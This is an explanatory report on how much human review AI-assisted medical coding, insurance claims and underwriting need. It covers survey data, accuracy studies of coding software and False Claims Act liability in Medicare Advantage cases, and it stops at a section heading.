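# How much human review AI-assisted medical coding, insurance claims and underwriting decisions need

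## Who decides, who signs, and what counts as review

Medical coding translates a patient's record into the standard codes that hospitals and doctors use to bill. In claims review, an insurer decides whether to pay a bill and how much to pay. In underwriting, which comes earlier, an insurer decides whether to cover an applicant and at what price. People once did most of this work with manuals and fixed rules. Software now proposes many of the decisions and issues some with no person involved, so American hospitals, insurers and regulators have had to settle how much of its output a qualified person must check. The answer depends partly on whom a mistake would harm and partly on what the reviewer actually does.

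### From the clinical note to the appeal

Suppose a woman with pneumonia spends three nights in hospital. Her physician writes up the examination, test results and treatment. A coder reads the record and picks a code for each diagnosis and procedure. Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, generally pays one sum for a whole inpatient stay. The amount depends on the stay's payment group, which the codes determine. One extra diagnosis, such as respiratory failure, can add thousands of dollars to the payment.

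Hospitals may already have used software twice by this point. *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), a brief from the health policy research organization KFF, describes hospitals that use "ambient scribes" and other tools to help with coding and billing. Ambient scribes are programs that turn a visit into a written summary and file it in the patient's record. KFF adds that such records can let providers maximize payment by assigning codes that pay higher rates.

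The hospital's billing office sends the codes to the insurer as a claim. For planned treatment, the insurer may have already decided, through prior authorization, whether it would pay. For an emergency admission like this one, it may review the case while the patient is still in the hospital or after she goes home. Some checks are clerical, such as whether she was a member that week, whether the claim is a duplicate, and whether the codes fit together. Others assess medical necessity, meaning whether a treatment is clinically justified for this patient under the plan's rules. The insurer can then pay in full, refuse to pay, hold the claim while it requests records, or replace a billed code with one that pays less (downcoding). Any of these outcomes except prompt payment in full is an adverse decision, as is an underwriter's refusal or surcharge.

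If the insurer refuses, the patient or the hospital can appeal, first to the insurer and then, for private coverage, to a reviewer independent of the plan. KFF describes tools that draft appeal letters from a patient's medical information, the plan documents and clinical guidelines. In a single case, different programs may therefore choose the codes, recommend the denial and draft the appeal.

Underwriting happens before there is any claim to dispute. A life insurer looks at an applicant's medical and prescription history, and a home insurer looks at the roof and the wildfire map. The insurer then accepts the applicant, charges a higher price or refuses coverage. The applicant may have no treating doctor to argue the case and little idea which piece of data counted against her. American health insurers do less underwriting than they once did, because federal law stops them from refusing individual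 applicants or charging them more based on their health.

### How many insurers use AI

The broadest count of health insurers using AI comes from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state insurance regulators coordinate. Sixteen states used their examination powers to question 93 health insurers, most of them large, and asked for answers by January 2025. According to NAIC's *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*, 78 of them, or 84 percent, were using AI or machine learning. The survey defined AI broadly enough to include generalized linear models, a statistical technique that insurers used long before it was called AI, so the 84 percent doesn't show how many had adopted newer systems.

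In *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis*, Pennsylvania's insurance commissioner, Humphreys (2025), reports that 92 percent of health insurers surveyed were using AI or machine learning, planning to use it or exploring it. He compares this with 88 percent of car insurers, 70 percent of home insurers and 58 percent of life insurers in earlier surveys. The comparison is rough because the car and home surveys left out generalized linear models.

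Insurers were much more willing to let software approve requests than deny them. Of the 76 that sold individual policies, 52 were using AI to review prior authorization requests for approval, or were planning or exploring it, and 29 of those had it in production. For denials, the corresponding numbers were nine and four. The survey's executive summary says 12 percent of companies "use" AI to deny requests, but that figure includes companies that were only researching it. One insurer said its model could only approve a request or pass it to a person.

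NAIC also asked what share of each company's algorithms, excluding generalized linear models, ran with no human intervention. Of 84 insurers, 54 answered none, 21 answered 5 percent, and two answered 75 percent. These answers are hard to interpret because they count algorithms, and a single algorithm may decide a handful of cases or several million. One respondent objected to this, asking, "By count of decisions or by impact of decisions?" The answers are also self-reported, although companies had less reason to distort them because the states had agreed not to use them to judge legal compliance.

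KFF was still citing the 84 percent in May 2026. Regulators have begun to examine companies one at a time. In March 2026, twelve states began testing a common set of questions about insurers' AI, according to Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance*. During drafting, the life insurers' trade association suggested leaving out algorithms that do not make decisions on their own. The working group declined because such algorithms still influence the people who decide (NAIC, 2026).

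### Levels of review

When a company says people oversee its software, it could mean any of several arrangements. These differ in which cases a person looks at, and therefore in which mistakes can go unnoticed.

| Level of review | Cases a person examines | Errors that can escape |
|---|---|---|
| Every case | All decisions, approvals included | Those the reviewer misses |
| Every adverse decision | Denials, reductions, delays, refusals, surcharges | All wrong approvals, plus the wrong adverse decisions the reviewer misses |
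| Uncertain cases | Those in which the software's confidence falls below a set threshold | Mistakes the software makes confidently |
| Audit sample | A random draw from all decisions, checked again | Nearly all errors outside the sample |
| Appeal only | Cases that someone contests | Every error that nobody contests |

Most systems combine these approaches. An insurer might let software approve routine requests, send every proposed denial to a nurse or physician, and audit a random sample of a few hundred approvals a month. Routing by confidence is often efficient, but it depends on the software assigning low confidence to the cases it gets wrong. A program that misreads a scanned page may still report high confidence in the result. An audit does little for the individual patient, since the decision has usually taken effect by the time anyone reviews it. But because the sample is random,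 its error rate is an estimate of the error rate among all the approvals.

### Sign-off and review

A sign-off is a named person's recorded approval of a decision, regardless of how much checking preceded it. Review means that a person examined the evidence in the case and had the power to change the result. The two can look identical in a claims database, because a physician who spent ten minutes with the chart and one who clicked through a queue both leave a name, a date and an outcome.

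Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, which rates insurers' financial strength, gave regulators a usable test for review in August 2026, according to the minutes from NAIC (2026). He said a review is meaningful only if the reviewer has the information, time and authority to challenge what the software produced.

Information is the least obvious of these. Imsirovic said that insurers commonly use AI to pull details out of medical records for underwriters and to prepare summaries for claims staff. If the summary leaves out a failed course of physiotherapy, even a careful reviewer who reads only the summary cannot notice the gap. Review in the full sense requires access to the underlying record and some reason to open it. Reviewers also need enough time, and someone who must clear 240 cases in an eight-hour day has two minutes for each. A reviewer may lack authority even where the job description grants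 it, for instance if she has to justify every departure from the software's recommendation but never has to justify agreeing with it.

Imsirovic also told the regulators that when he asks insurers about governance, they most consistently answer that a human is in the loop. He hears this mostly in conversation and has seen little documentation to support it. This is one analyst's impression, since AM Best has no formal process for collecting such data, but it is consistent with the direction regulators are taking. Legal 500's *NAIC Releases Version 7.0 Of Its AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* (2026) summarizes a draft set of optional questions for examiners about whether reviewers can actually reverse or escalate a decision, whether overrides happen and are recorded, and whether reviewers are qualified to judge the tool. The draft does not itself require insurers to review anything.

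A few companies already watch for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when the evidence contradicts it. One insurer in the NAIC survey said it does this by monitoring how long staff take to make decisions. Very short times would be a warning sign, but long times prove less because a person can have a file open without reading it.

The difference between approving a decision and examining it can also matter legally when no AI is involved. KFF describes a case in which the US Department of Labor accused a large claims administrator of automatically denying claims in bulk, without judging medical necessity for each patient. The settlement set up a fund to compensate people whose claims were improperly denied.

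### Who is qualified to sign

The people who sign these decisions hold different credentials. A physician needs a licence from a state medical board. Many states also license adjusters, who investigate and settle claims for the insurer, chiefly in property, motor and workers' compensation insurance. Medical coders usually earn a certification by examination from a private body such as AAPC or the American Health Information Management Association. Employers often require this, but states generally do not. Underwriters usually need neither a licence nor a certificate, though many take voluntary professional qualifications. States regulate their work through the insurer, which needs permission to do business there.

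The law reserves certain work for people who hold a licence. A board can investigate a complaint and suspend or revoke the licence, and with it the person's right to do that work. A licence also makes its holder answerable for the decision, and the holder cannot pass the blame to a vendor. Certification does some of this less effectively, because a private body can withdraw a coder's credential but cannot stop her from coding for an employer that no longer requires one. The hospital or doctor who submits the bill remains answerable for the codes on it.

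A medical licence covers medicine as a whole, so an eye surgeon may be legally entitled to rule on a request for spinal surgery. Some rules therefore require a clinical peer, a licensed clinician with training comparable to that of the clinician who ordered the care. Illinois requires one for denials based on medical necessity. States have not always agreed that an insurer's medical director is practising medicine when he refuses payment. In states that don't consider this practising medicine, a medical board may have little authority over him. The right qualification also depends on the question. Most physicians have never trained as coders, and a certified coder can often judge better whether a billing code follows the coding rules, but has no authority to decide whether the treatment was necessary.

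### Errors in both directions

Hospitals and insurers can both err in either direction, and the direction affects who is harmed. If a hospital bills for a more serious pneumonia than the record supports, the insurer or Medicare overpays, and the patient's share may rise too. If it leaves out a diagnosis that belongs on the bill, it loses money it has earned. An insurer that wrongly denies a claim can leave the patient untreated or in debt. If it wrongly approves one, it loses money, its other members pay through their premiums, and occasionally a patient is exposed to a procedure she did not need. In underwriting, wrongly refusing an applicant harms that person, while wrongly accepting one costs the insurer and its other policyholders money.

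Wrongful denials are easier to notice than overpayments, because patients know when they have been denied and may fight it, while hardly anyone complains that an insurer paid too readily. Concentrating human review on adverse decisions is defensible because it protects the party least able to absorb the loss, but it leaves overpayment and overbilling to whatever separate auditing the insurer or the government does.

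Four rates describe how well the review works, and people often confuse them. A hypothetical example helps distinguish them. Software recommends denying 1,000 claims; 900 of the recommendations are right and 100 are wrong. A nurse reviews them all and reverses 40 of the wrong recommendations and, by mistake, 18 of the right ones. The insurer therefore issues 942 denials, of which 60 are wrong. Patients appeal 20 of these, and 12 of the appeals succeed.

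| Rate | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Share of automated recommendations that the reviewer changes before the insurer issues the decision | 58 of 1,000, or 5.8% |
| Detection rate | Share of wrong automated decisions that the reviewer catches and corrects | 40 of 100, or 40% |
| False correction rate | Share of right automated decisions that the reviewer changes to wrong ones | 18 of 900, or 2% |
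| Overturn rate | Share of appealed decisions that the appeal reverses | 12 of 20, or 60% |

About 6 percent of the issued denials were wrong (60 of 942), even though 60 percent of appealed denials were overturned. The overturn rate was higher because patients appealed very few denials, and the ones they chose were more likely than average to be mistakes. The appeal figures do not include the nurse's 18 wrong approvals.

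The override rate can mislead just as badly. The nurse's 58 changes reduced the number of wrong results from 100 to 78. A reviewer who reversed 58 recommendations at random would have the same override rate, but on average would correct about six wrong denials and reverse about 52 right ones, leaving roughly 146 errors. An insurer can get its override and overturn rates from its own records. To learn the other two, it has to establish the right answers independently, for example by having a second qualified person review an audit sample without seeing the software's recommendation or the first reviewer's decision.

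## Automated medical coding: how accurate it is and what a checker can find

Two competent medical coders who read the same record often choose different codes, and sometimes both choices are acceptable. The right answer is therefore hard to establish, which makes every accuracy figure for coding software harder to interpret and affects how much a reviewer's correction improves the coding.

### How the software codes a case

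American providers report diagnoses in ICD-10-CM, which has about 72,000 billable codes. They report office visits and most procedures in CPT, a set of about 10,000 codes that the American Medical Association maintains. Hospitals report inpatient procedures in a separate code set.

An automated system takes the documents for one encounter, such as a visit note or a discharge summary, and proposes codes in one of two ways. A classifier scores every code on a fixed list and keeps those above a threshold. A large language model generates the codes as text, which is more flexible but can produce codes that do not exist, so developers often check the output against the official list.

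*LearnActCoder* (Ghaffari, Sen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind from Optum, the health services arm of UnitedHealth Group. One agent (a language model with a set task) reads the discharge summary and proposes codes, each with a confidence score and supporting evidence. A lookup program checks that each code exists and supplies its official description. Another agent compares the proposed codes with the summary and either accepts them or returns them for revision, for up to three rounds.

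A billing department can then use the confidence scores to decide which claims a coder reviews. If every code scores above a cut-off and the claim passes the usual billing checks, the claim goes out without a coder seeing it. Otherwise it goes into a queue for a coder, who sees the proposed codes beside the note and accepts, changes or adds to them. The best cut-off depends on how common errors are and how much they cost. The scores also have to be calibrated, so that about nine in ten of the codes scored at 0.9 are right.

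It is unclear what share of American cases is coded without a human coder. None of the studies discussed here measured it. Most of them ran software on old records, and at the one hospital that used the software in daily work, a coder verified every case. Vendors quote rates for their own products, but these mean little unless the reader knows which cases the system was allowed to attempt.

### Two teams and the same 110 notes

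*Decomposing Error and Style in Automated Clinical Coding* (Shing, Moriarty and colleagues at Amazon, 2026) provides the best evidence on how much coders differ. It compares the diagnosis codes that two teams independently assigned to 110 outpatient encounters from a public collection. One team had two people code each note and then settle their differences, while the other had one person code each note.

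The study uses two measures of agreement. One is Jaccard similarity, the number of codes both coders assigned divided by the number of codes at least one of them assigned. If one coder assigns codes for pneumonia, respiratory failure and diabetes, and another assigns codes for pneumonia, respiratory failure and a history of smoking, they share two of four codes, so the similarity is 50 percent.

F1 is calculated with one list as the answer key. Precision (P) is the share of proposed codes that appear in the key, and recall (R) is the share of the key's codes that the coder proposed. Both are two out of three here. F1 combines them as 2PR/(P + R), which gives 67 percent, a higher score than Jaccard similarity gives for the same disagreement.

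The two teams' average Jaccard similarity was 73 percent. Two clinical coders then audited every code and judged 202 of one team's 225 codes (90 percent) and 197 of the other's 228 (86 percent) to be defensible. Removing the rejected codes raised the similarity only to 77 percent, so those codes accounted for about four of the 27 percentage points of disagreement.

In one note where the teams still disagreed, both coded constipation, but one used the code for an unspecified type and the other used a more specific code. One team also coded quadriplegia, and the other coded that the patient had not had a COVID-19 vaccination. The two lists had no code in common, but an auditor judged all four codes defensible.

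The audit may have been lenient. The auditors saw both teams' codes side by side and had to write a reason only when they rejected one. They also judged only the codes the teams had assigned, so they would not have found a diagnosis both teams had overlooked.

Shing and colleagues attribute much of the remaining disagreement to coding style, meaning a coder's or site's habits about what to code and how much documentation to require. To test this, they described style on ten scales, one of which runs from coding only the main complaint to coding every problem in the record. A language model scored a sample of each site's past cases on these scales, and the researchers added the averaged description to the instructions of the coding model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, without retraining it. They also tried setting every scale to its maximum, which meant instructing the model to code as expansively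 as possible.

| Records and answer key | F1 with no style description | F1 with the site's style | F1 with the most expansive style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outpatient notes based on conversations | 44.5 | 59.1 | 31.0 |
| Outpatient notes from several hospitals | 28.8 | 55.2 | 14.4 |
| The 110 shared notes, two-coder team's codes | 47.7 | 69.6 | 27.5 |
| The 110 shared notes, single-coder team's codes | 45.8 | 65.9 | 25.3 |
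| Inpatient discharge summaries | 48.8 | 46.1 | 38.4 |

Adding the description of the site's style raised these diagnosis-code scores by 15 to 26 points on outpatient notes and slightly lowered them on inpatient records. The researchers suspect that their scales fit inpatient records badly because they drew them up from outpatient cases with about two codes each, while an inpatient stay averages 14.5. For CPT codes, the description raised the score from 60.2 to 65.6 on one set of notes and lowered it from 59.9 to 58.3 on the other. Across all five sets, four ways of prompting a model scored between 39 and 49 for diagnosis codes without the description and between 52 and 56 with it.

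The gains show that the model can imitate a site's habits, without showing that its codes became more correct, because the description came from that site's own codes. The ten scales gave the two teams nearly identical profiles, so they missed most of what made the teams differ. Some of the disagreement attributed to "style" therefore remains unexplained.

If the researchers had scored one human team against the other as they scored the software, the average F1 would have been between 73 and 84, the range that corresponds to the teams' Jaccard similarity of 73 percent. The model scored 66 to 70 with help and 46 to 48 without it.

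A checker's disagreement therefore does not prove an error. When a second coder changes a code, the auditor still has to check whether the record supports the original. Otherwise, a hospital may count a difference in coding habits as a mistake and pay someone to replace one acceptable code with another. The same caution applies when an insurer's software arrives at a lower-paying code and the insurer downcodes the claim, a practice Indiana law now regulates.

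Agreement also doesn't prove that a code is right. Shing and colleagues note that some habits come close to breaking the rules, such as coding a diagnosis that the physician called only probable, which American outpatient rules forbid. If the software and the reviewer share the habit, the reviewer will approve the code.

### How often human coders are wrong

Studies of human coders find more errors than the Amazon audit did, partly because they apply a stricter test. Azzeri, Wan Musaludin and colleagues (2026), in *Factors Affecting the Accuracy of Clinical Coding in the Casemix System*, sampled 445 inpatient discharges from a Malaysian teaching hospital in 2023. A medical officer and a coding expert agreed on the principal diagnosis code for each discharge without seeing the original code, and a senior expert settled disputes. The hospital's coders had chosen a different code in 105 cases,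 an error rate of 24 percent.

The test counted nearly correct codes as errors. It also left out secondary diagnoses and procedures, and the researchers did not check how many of the errors changed the hospital's payment. Four coders did all the coding, so the figure describes a small department. The figure is still within the usual range. Azzeri and colleagues cite an earlier systematic review by Burns and others that found a median accuracy of 83 percent, with studies ranging from 51 to 98 percent.

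Coding accuracy depended more on the physician's discharge summary than on the coder's background. When the summary stated the principal diagnosis in full, coders were right 81 percent of the time. When it left the diagnosis blank, abbreviated it or gave only a term such as "fever", they were right about 40 percent of the time. Neither a degree nor ten years of service made a statistically significant difference. A reviewer who reads the same deficient summary has the same problem as the coder, and often the only remedy is to ask the physician for the diagnosis.

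### Results by specialty

*Application of Clinical Department–Specific AI-Assisted Coding Using Taiwan Diagnosis-Related Groups* (Lu, Liou and colleagues, 2025) is one of the few published comparisons of software and coders across departments. It covers 2,632 discharges from a hospital in Taiwan from February to April 2023. These were about a sixth of all discharges, because the researchers excluded patients who underwent procedures, incomplete records and stays outside the payment system. They counted a code as correct if it matched the coding professional's. The coders apparently saw the software's suggestions first, which would tend to increase agreement.

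By that standard, the software got every code right in 11 percent of cases in February, 18 percent in March and 20 percent in April. It missed the primary diagnosis altogether in 24 to 32 percent of cases each month.

Agreement was better on the broad category of disease. The researchers measured it with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.87 for infectious diseases, 0.85 for respiratory and 0.78 for digestive, but 0.61 for circulatory, 0.51 for endocrine and 0.42 for pregnancy and childbirth. High scores are easier to reach at this level because confusing pneumonia with asthma, for example, still counts as agreement, since both are respiratory.

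Lu and colleagues also compared the payment weights from the two sets of codes. In rehabilitation medicine, the software's codes averaged 0.85 and the coders' 1.21, so billing from the software's codes would have cut the hospital's payment by roughly 30 percent. The software's weights were also significantly lower in neurosurgery and neurology. There was no significant difference in cardiology, nephrology and urology, and the researchers suggest considering the software for departments like these.

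That is weak support for dropping review. Overpayments and underpayments can cancel out in a department's average while individual bills are wrong. Some departments also had too few cases to reveal even a large gap. In orthopaedics the software's average weight was 23 percent below the coders', but the difference was not statistically significant because there were only 13 patients.

The Taiwanese paper reports an error rate of 1.9 percent for human coders, far below the 24 percent found in Malaysia. Much of this gap probably comes from how the researchers looked for errors. In Taiwan, a coder rechecked the record only when the software disagreed with the original coding, whereas the Malaysian experts recoded every case blind. Checking only the disagreements misses mistakes that the software and the coder share.

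Software looks considerably better when judges ask whether a code is good enough. *Exploring the consistency, quality and challenges in manual and automated coding* (Del-Pinto, Demetriou and colleagues, 2025) used lists of diagnoses from outpatient letters at an English rheumatology department. Two rheumatologists and a commercial program coded the diagnoses in SNOMED CT, a vocabulary for clinical records that American providers do not use for billing. A panel of clinicians then agreed on reference codes for 102 entries and rated the results.

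The program matched the reference exactly in 62 percent of cases, and the rheumatologists did so in 78 percent. But the panel rated 88 percent of the program's answers good or acceptable, compared with 98 percent of the rheumatologists'. The two rheumatologists sat on the panel that rated them, which may have raised their scores.

Entries with several diagnoses were much harder to code than entries with one. For single-diagnosis entries, the program's code was exact or one step away in the SNOMED hierarchy 91 percent of the time, close to the rheumatologists' 93 percent. For entries with several diagnoses, the program matched none exactly and the rheumatologists matched only 21 percent. In one entry about blocked heart arteries, the program read "RAD" as reactive airway disease and added a lung condition. A reviewer with the letter open would catch that error at once, but one who saw only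 a list of plausible diagnoses might not.

### Trained models and coding agents

The Optum agents ran on GPT-5 without special training, but other researchers have trained models specifically for medical coding. Cook, Wyatt and colleagues (2026), in *Training a Large Language Model for Medical Coding*, trained Meta's Llama 3 on invented clinical notes to avoid exposing patients' records. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Post-Training Turn LLMs into Good Medical Coders?*, trained small language models on real discharge summaries, then rewarded them for code lists with a higher F1. Cheng, Liesaputra and Trotman (2026), in *CoLa-ICD*, built a classifier designed to do better on rare codes.

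| Study | What counted as correct | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ghaffari and colleagues | Codes in the hospital's billing records | 40 to 47 for diagnoses and 12 to 26 for procedures and services, depending on the records |
| Cook and colleagues, invented notes | Codes that the note-generating process had assigned | 70 for diagnoses, 74 for CPT |
| Cook and colleagues, expert check | Those of the assigned diagnosis codes that experts approved | 44 |
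| Wang and colleagues | The hospital's codes, leaving out the rarest | 59 for all remaining codes, 74 for the 50 commonest |
| Cheng and colleagues | The hospital's codes | 66 for the commonest codes, 20 for the rarest |

The scores in the table cannot be used to rank the systems, because the studies used different notes, lists of codes and ways of averaging. The three studies that used hospital records all took them from the same Boston hospital. Newer models may well do better. The scores also depend heavily on the answer key. Cook and colleagues' model scored 70 on notes from the process that had produced its training data, and 44 on 100 notes whose answer key experts had vetted.

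The 44 combines a recall of 86 percent with a precision of 32 percent. The model found most of the approved codes, but a coder using it would have to consider striking out about two of every three suggestions. Some of those suggestions may have been supportable, because the experts judged only codes already on the list, so a valid suggestion missing from it counted as an error. Cook and colleagues recommend using such models to assist coders, not replace them.

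In the Optum results, 99.9 percent of the diagnosis codes the agents proposed existed in the official list, but only about four in ten appeared in the billing record for the patient's stay. A program can catch invented codes by looking them up in the list, but a person needs to check whether the patient had the disease.

Reviewers also need to look for codes that the AI missed. In a set of 25 older discharge summaries, Ghaffari and colleagues found 1,028 mismatches between the agents' codes and the billing records, and 551 of them were codes that the agents had failed to propose. A reviewer who checks only the suggested codes will not see these. A quarter of all mismatches appeared to involve information missing from the discharge summary, so a reviewer would have to open the rest of the chart to find them. This estimate is rough because a language model sorted the mismatches and no professional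 coder checked its work.

Automated coding remains weak on rare codes. Cheng and colleagues' classifier scored 66 on codes that appeared more than 500 times in its training data and 20 on codes that appeared ten times or fewer. The rare group contained 19,532 codes, three-quarters of all the codes in the data. Wang and colleagues first removed codes with fewer than ten training examples, so their score of 59 doesn't cover such codes. In their tests, an established type of classifier still scored slightly higher on the full set, at 60.

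### The 95 percent target

Coding managers commonly expect 95 percent accuracy from their staff, and vendors have adopted the same figure for software. The origin of this convention is unclear, and none of the studies here provides a basis for it. Medicare does not accept an error rate of one code in 20, and a provider may face repayment or penalties for wrong codes.

The 95 percent target also means little without a definition of what is counted. If it applies to individual codes and errors are independent, a coder who meets it will get every code right on almost 90 percent of outpatient visits with two or three codes, but on less than half of inpatient stays with 14 or 15. To get every code right on 95 percent of those inpatient stays, the coder would need to be right on about 99.6 percent of individual codes. A department can also score well despite leaving out codes if its auditors check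 only the codes on the bill.

Whether anyone can reach 95 percent depends on the test. If an auditor wrote a single answer key for the Amazon notes and scored both teams by F1, at least one team would score below 95 whatever the key, even if both had submitted only defensible codes. A team that scores 95 has a Jaccard similarity to the key of at least 90.5 percent, so two teams that both scored 95 would have to be at least 81 percent similar to each other. The teams were 73 percent similar, and 77 percent after the audit removed every code it found indefensible.

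Requiring codes to be defensible is a more attainable standard, though neither Amazon team reached 95 percent on that either. The English rheumatologists reached 98 percent, but on short entries that already named the diagnosis. A hospital that wants a usable target would do better to set separate limits for indefensible codes, omitted codes and errors that change the payment. It would also have to apply the same limits to its human coders, because a buyer learns very little from a vendor's comparison of its software with a perfect coder or a bad one.

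### Which cases could skip the coder

None of this evidence justifies leaving a whole specialty unreviewed. In Taiwan, coding was most accurate for respiratory and infectious disease, but only on the broad category, and payment often depends on finer distinctions, such as whether a patient with pneumonia also had respiratory failure. Vendors often start with radiology because its reports are short and its range of codes is narrow, but these studies did not test it separately.

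Procedure codes should keep a human check, because automated coding scored only about 60 on them in the Amazon study and no higher than 26 in Optum's. So should rare codes, the principal diagnosis of an inpatient stay, and any record in which the physician has not clearly stated the diagnosis. A claim is submitted as a whole, so one such code is enough to send the case to a coder. With 14 or 15 codes per stay, most inpatient cases will need a coder.

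The most plausible candidates for release without human review are common diagnoses in outpatient notes, stated plainly and one to an entry. In the English study, software came close to clinicians on these. But the study covered one department and coded in a vocabulary not used for billing, so a hospital would first need to have its own coders recode a sample without seeing the software's codes. It would then need to keep auditing a random share of the codes it releases.

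Payment rules also affect which codes need review. Under ordinary fee-for-service billing, most payments to doctors depend on the procedure codes, and a slightly wrong diagnosis code often changes nothing. Medicare Advantage, in which private plans cover Medicare patients, pays plans more for members with more serious diagnoses. Shing and colleagues cite research by Geruso and Layton, which found that similar patients get risk scores 6 to 16 percent higher in these plans than in traditional Medicare. A diabetes code that could safely skip review under fee-for-service billing may therefore need a coder's attention under Medicare Advantage.

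## Liability for wrong codes: Medicare audits and the False Claims Act

Under Medicare Advantage, one diabetes code can raise what the government pays for a member for a whole year. Medicare pays the private plan a fixed monthly amount per member, multiplied by a risk score that predicts the member's medical costs. Someone with average expected costs scores about 1.0. The score depends on age, sex and the previous year's diagnoses, which Medicare sorts into categories, each with its own weight.

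### What one diagnosis adds to a payment

If Medicare paid a plan $12,000 a year for a member with a risk score of 1.0, and diabetes had a weight of 0.17, adding the diagnosis would raise the year's payment by 0.17 × $12,000, or $2,040. These round figures leave out several adjustments, but the result is realistic. KFF Health News' *Kaiser Permanente To Pay $556 Million in Record Medicare Advantage Fraud Settlement* describes a government complaint alleging that roughly half a million added diagnoses brought the insurer about $1 billion in improper payments, or about $2,000 each.

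An accurate diagnosis does not always qualify a plan for payment. The Department of Justice's *Kaiser Permanente Affiliates Pay $556M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations* states that the record of a face-to-face visit must support the diagnosis and that, at an outpatient visit, the condition must have required or affected the patient's care. If a man with diabetes sees his doctor only about a sprained wrist, and the diabetes plays no part in his care, the plan cannot use that visit to claim the $2,040.

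A second code in the same category usually adds nothing to the payment, so one unsupported diabetes code among several supported ones leaves it unchanged. A plan with limited review time would therefore do well to start with categories that have only one code.

### When a wrong code becomes a false claim

A plan or provider generally has to return money it was not entitled to, whatever the reason for the mistake. The False Claims Act, the federal government's main civil law against overcharging, adds much heavier liability for anyone who "knowingly" submits a false claim, causes someone else to submit one, or keeps an overpayment. The falsehood must also be material, meaning that it could influence payment.

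A person acts knowingly under the Act if they know the information is false, deliberately avoid learning the truth, or recklessly disregard whether it is true. The government does not have to prove an intent to defraud, but an honest mistake or ordinary carelessness is not enough. In 2023 the Supreme Court held, in a case against the SuperValu pharmacy chain, that whether a defendant acted knowingly depends on what it believed when it submitted the claims. A company that thought its claims were wrong cannot escape liability by later pointing to a reasonable reading of the rules that would have allowed them.

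A defendant who loses a False Claims Act case owes three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each false claim, currently about $14,000 to $28,000. For the $2,040 diagnosis, triple damages would be $6,120, and the total would be roughly $20,000 to $34,000 if a court counted it as one claim. Private citizens, often employees, can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of what it recovers, so a coder whose company ignores their warnings could file a suit.

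The False Claims Act doesn't forbid a hospital from billing AI-assigned codes that no one has read. A court would ask what the hospital's managers knew about the software's errors and what they did about them. Suppose a hospital has its own coders recode a random sample without seeing the software's codes, finds few unsupported codes, fixes the causes and keeps auditing. If a wrong code still gets through, the hospital has to repay the money, but the government would struggle to show recklessness. If another hospital buys the same program relying on the vendor's assurances, never tests it, and ignores coders who complain that it codes complications patients didn't have, its ignorance looks deliberate. Many hospitals will fall between these two, and the law is unsettled for them.

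Neither the False Claims Act nor the Medicare statute sets a share of codes that a person must check. The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services, who audits Medicare, came closest in 2000, in voluntary guidance for small medical practices. The inspector general suggested five to ten records per physician as a basic guide for a periodic audit, but said there was no set formula. A sample of that size might reveal a doctor who habitually bills too high, but it would be little help in detecting software that makes a rare mistake across a million claims.

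A provider that identifies an overpayment in an audit generally has 60 days to report and return it, and knowingly keeping the money can violate the False Claims Act. This gives managers a reason not to audit, but avoiding audits is also risky because the Act treats deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

Repayment and fraud are separate questions. Mondaq's *Medicare Advantage Under Continued Scrutiny* describes HealthSun, a Medicare Advantage insurer that refunded $53 million in overpayments. Prosecutors charged a former executive over the claims, and a jury acquitted the executive in 2025.

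### Reviews that only added codes

In January 2026, affiliates of Kaiser Permanente, which runs both health plans and medical groups, agreed to pay $556 million to settle False Claims Act allegations covering 2009 to 2018. Bass, Berry & Sims' *Kaiser Permanente Affiliates Settle Medicare Risk Adjustment Fraud Case for $556 Million* calls it the largest settlement of its kind.

According to the Department of Justice, Kaiser searched patients' past records for diagnoses it had not yet submitted to Medicare. It then sent queries urging physicians to add them to the notes of earlier visits, often months and sometimes more than a year after the visit. Many of the additions allegedly had nothing to do with the visit. The government also alleged that Kaiser set targets for physicians and facilities, tied bonuses to them, and ignored warnings from its doctors and its compliance office's audits.

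On this account, a licensed physician had approved the added diagnoses. Requiring a clinician's sign-off would have changed nothing, because Kaiser was allegedly pressing clinicians to approve the diagnoses. Software that searches records for missed diagnoses could repeat this pattern much faster if it sends physicians only suggestions that raise payment and the plan tracks how many they accept.

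Kaiser admitted no wrongdoing, and no court decided whether it was liable. The company said it settled to avoid the delay, uncertainty and cost of more litigation, and described the whistleblowers' cases as a dispute over how to interpret Medicare's billing requirements. That defence has some force when the question is whether a chronic illness "affected" a visit. It would not apply to a diagnosis the patient never had, and under the SuperValu decision it would also depend on what Kaiser's managers believed at the time.

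Other cases concern chart reviews, in which a plan pays coders to reread members' medical records after the visits. A one-way review looks for diagnoses to add but doesn't check whether the records support those already submitted. Suppose coders reread 1,000 charts and find 80 supported diagnoses that the plan missed and 50 submitted diagnoses that the charts don't support. If each diagnosis is worth $2,000 to the plan, a two-way review, which also removes unsupported diagnoses, would bring in a net $60,000. A one-way review would bring in $160,000 and leave $100,000 of overpayments in place. If all the added codes are correct, an audit of only those codes would find nothing wrong.

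The Justice Department made such allegations against Cigna, which settled for $172 million in 2023, and has sued UnitedHealth and Anthem over similar reviews. In January 2026, Mintz's *Medicare Advantage Under The Microscope* described the UnitedHealth and Anthem cases as still being litigated.

UnitedHealth denies that it overcharged, and the government has had trouble proving that it did. In March 2025 a special master, appointed by the court to assess the evidence, recommended a ruling for the company because the government had not shown that the disputed diagnoses were wrong. The government had relied heavily on the fact that UnitedHealth's own chart reviewers did not find those diagnoses. Coders often disagree about the same record, so one reviewer not finding a code is fairly weak evidence that the chart doesn't support it. But it is a good reason to check the chart again, which UnitedHealth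 could have done because it had the charts.

Medicare could also remove the incentive for one-sided chart reviews instead of policing them. In January 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS, 2026) proposed to stop counting diagnoses from chart reviews that a plan cannot link to a particular visit. It estimated that the change would lower average payments to plans by 1.53 percent. Mondaq reports that some senators want to go further and exclude diagnoses from all chart reviews. That would exclude correct diagnoses along with doubtful ones, but plans would have little reason to pay for reviews that look only for diagnoses to add.

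### The government's own audits

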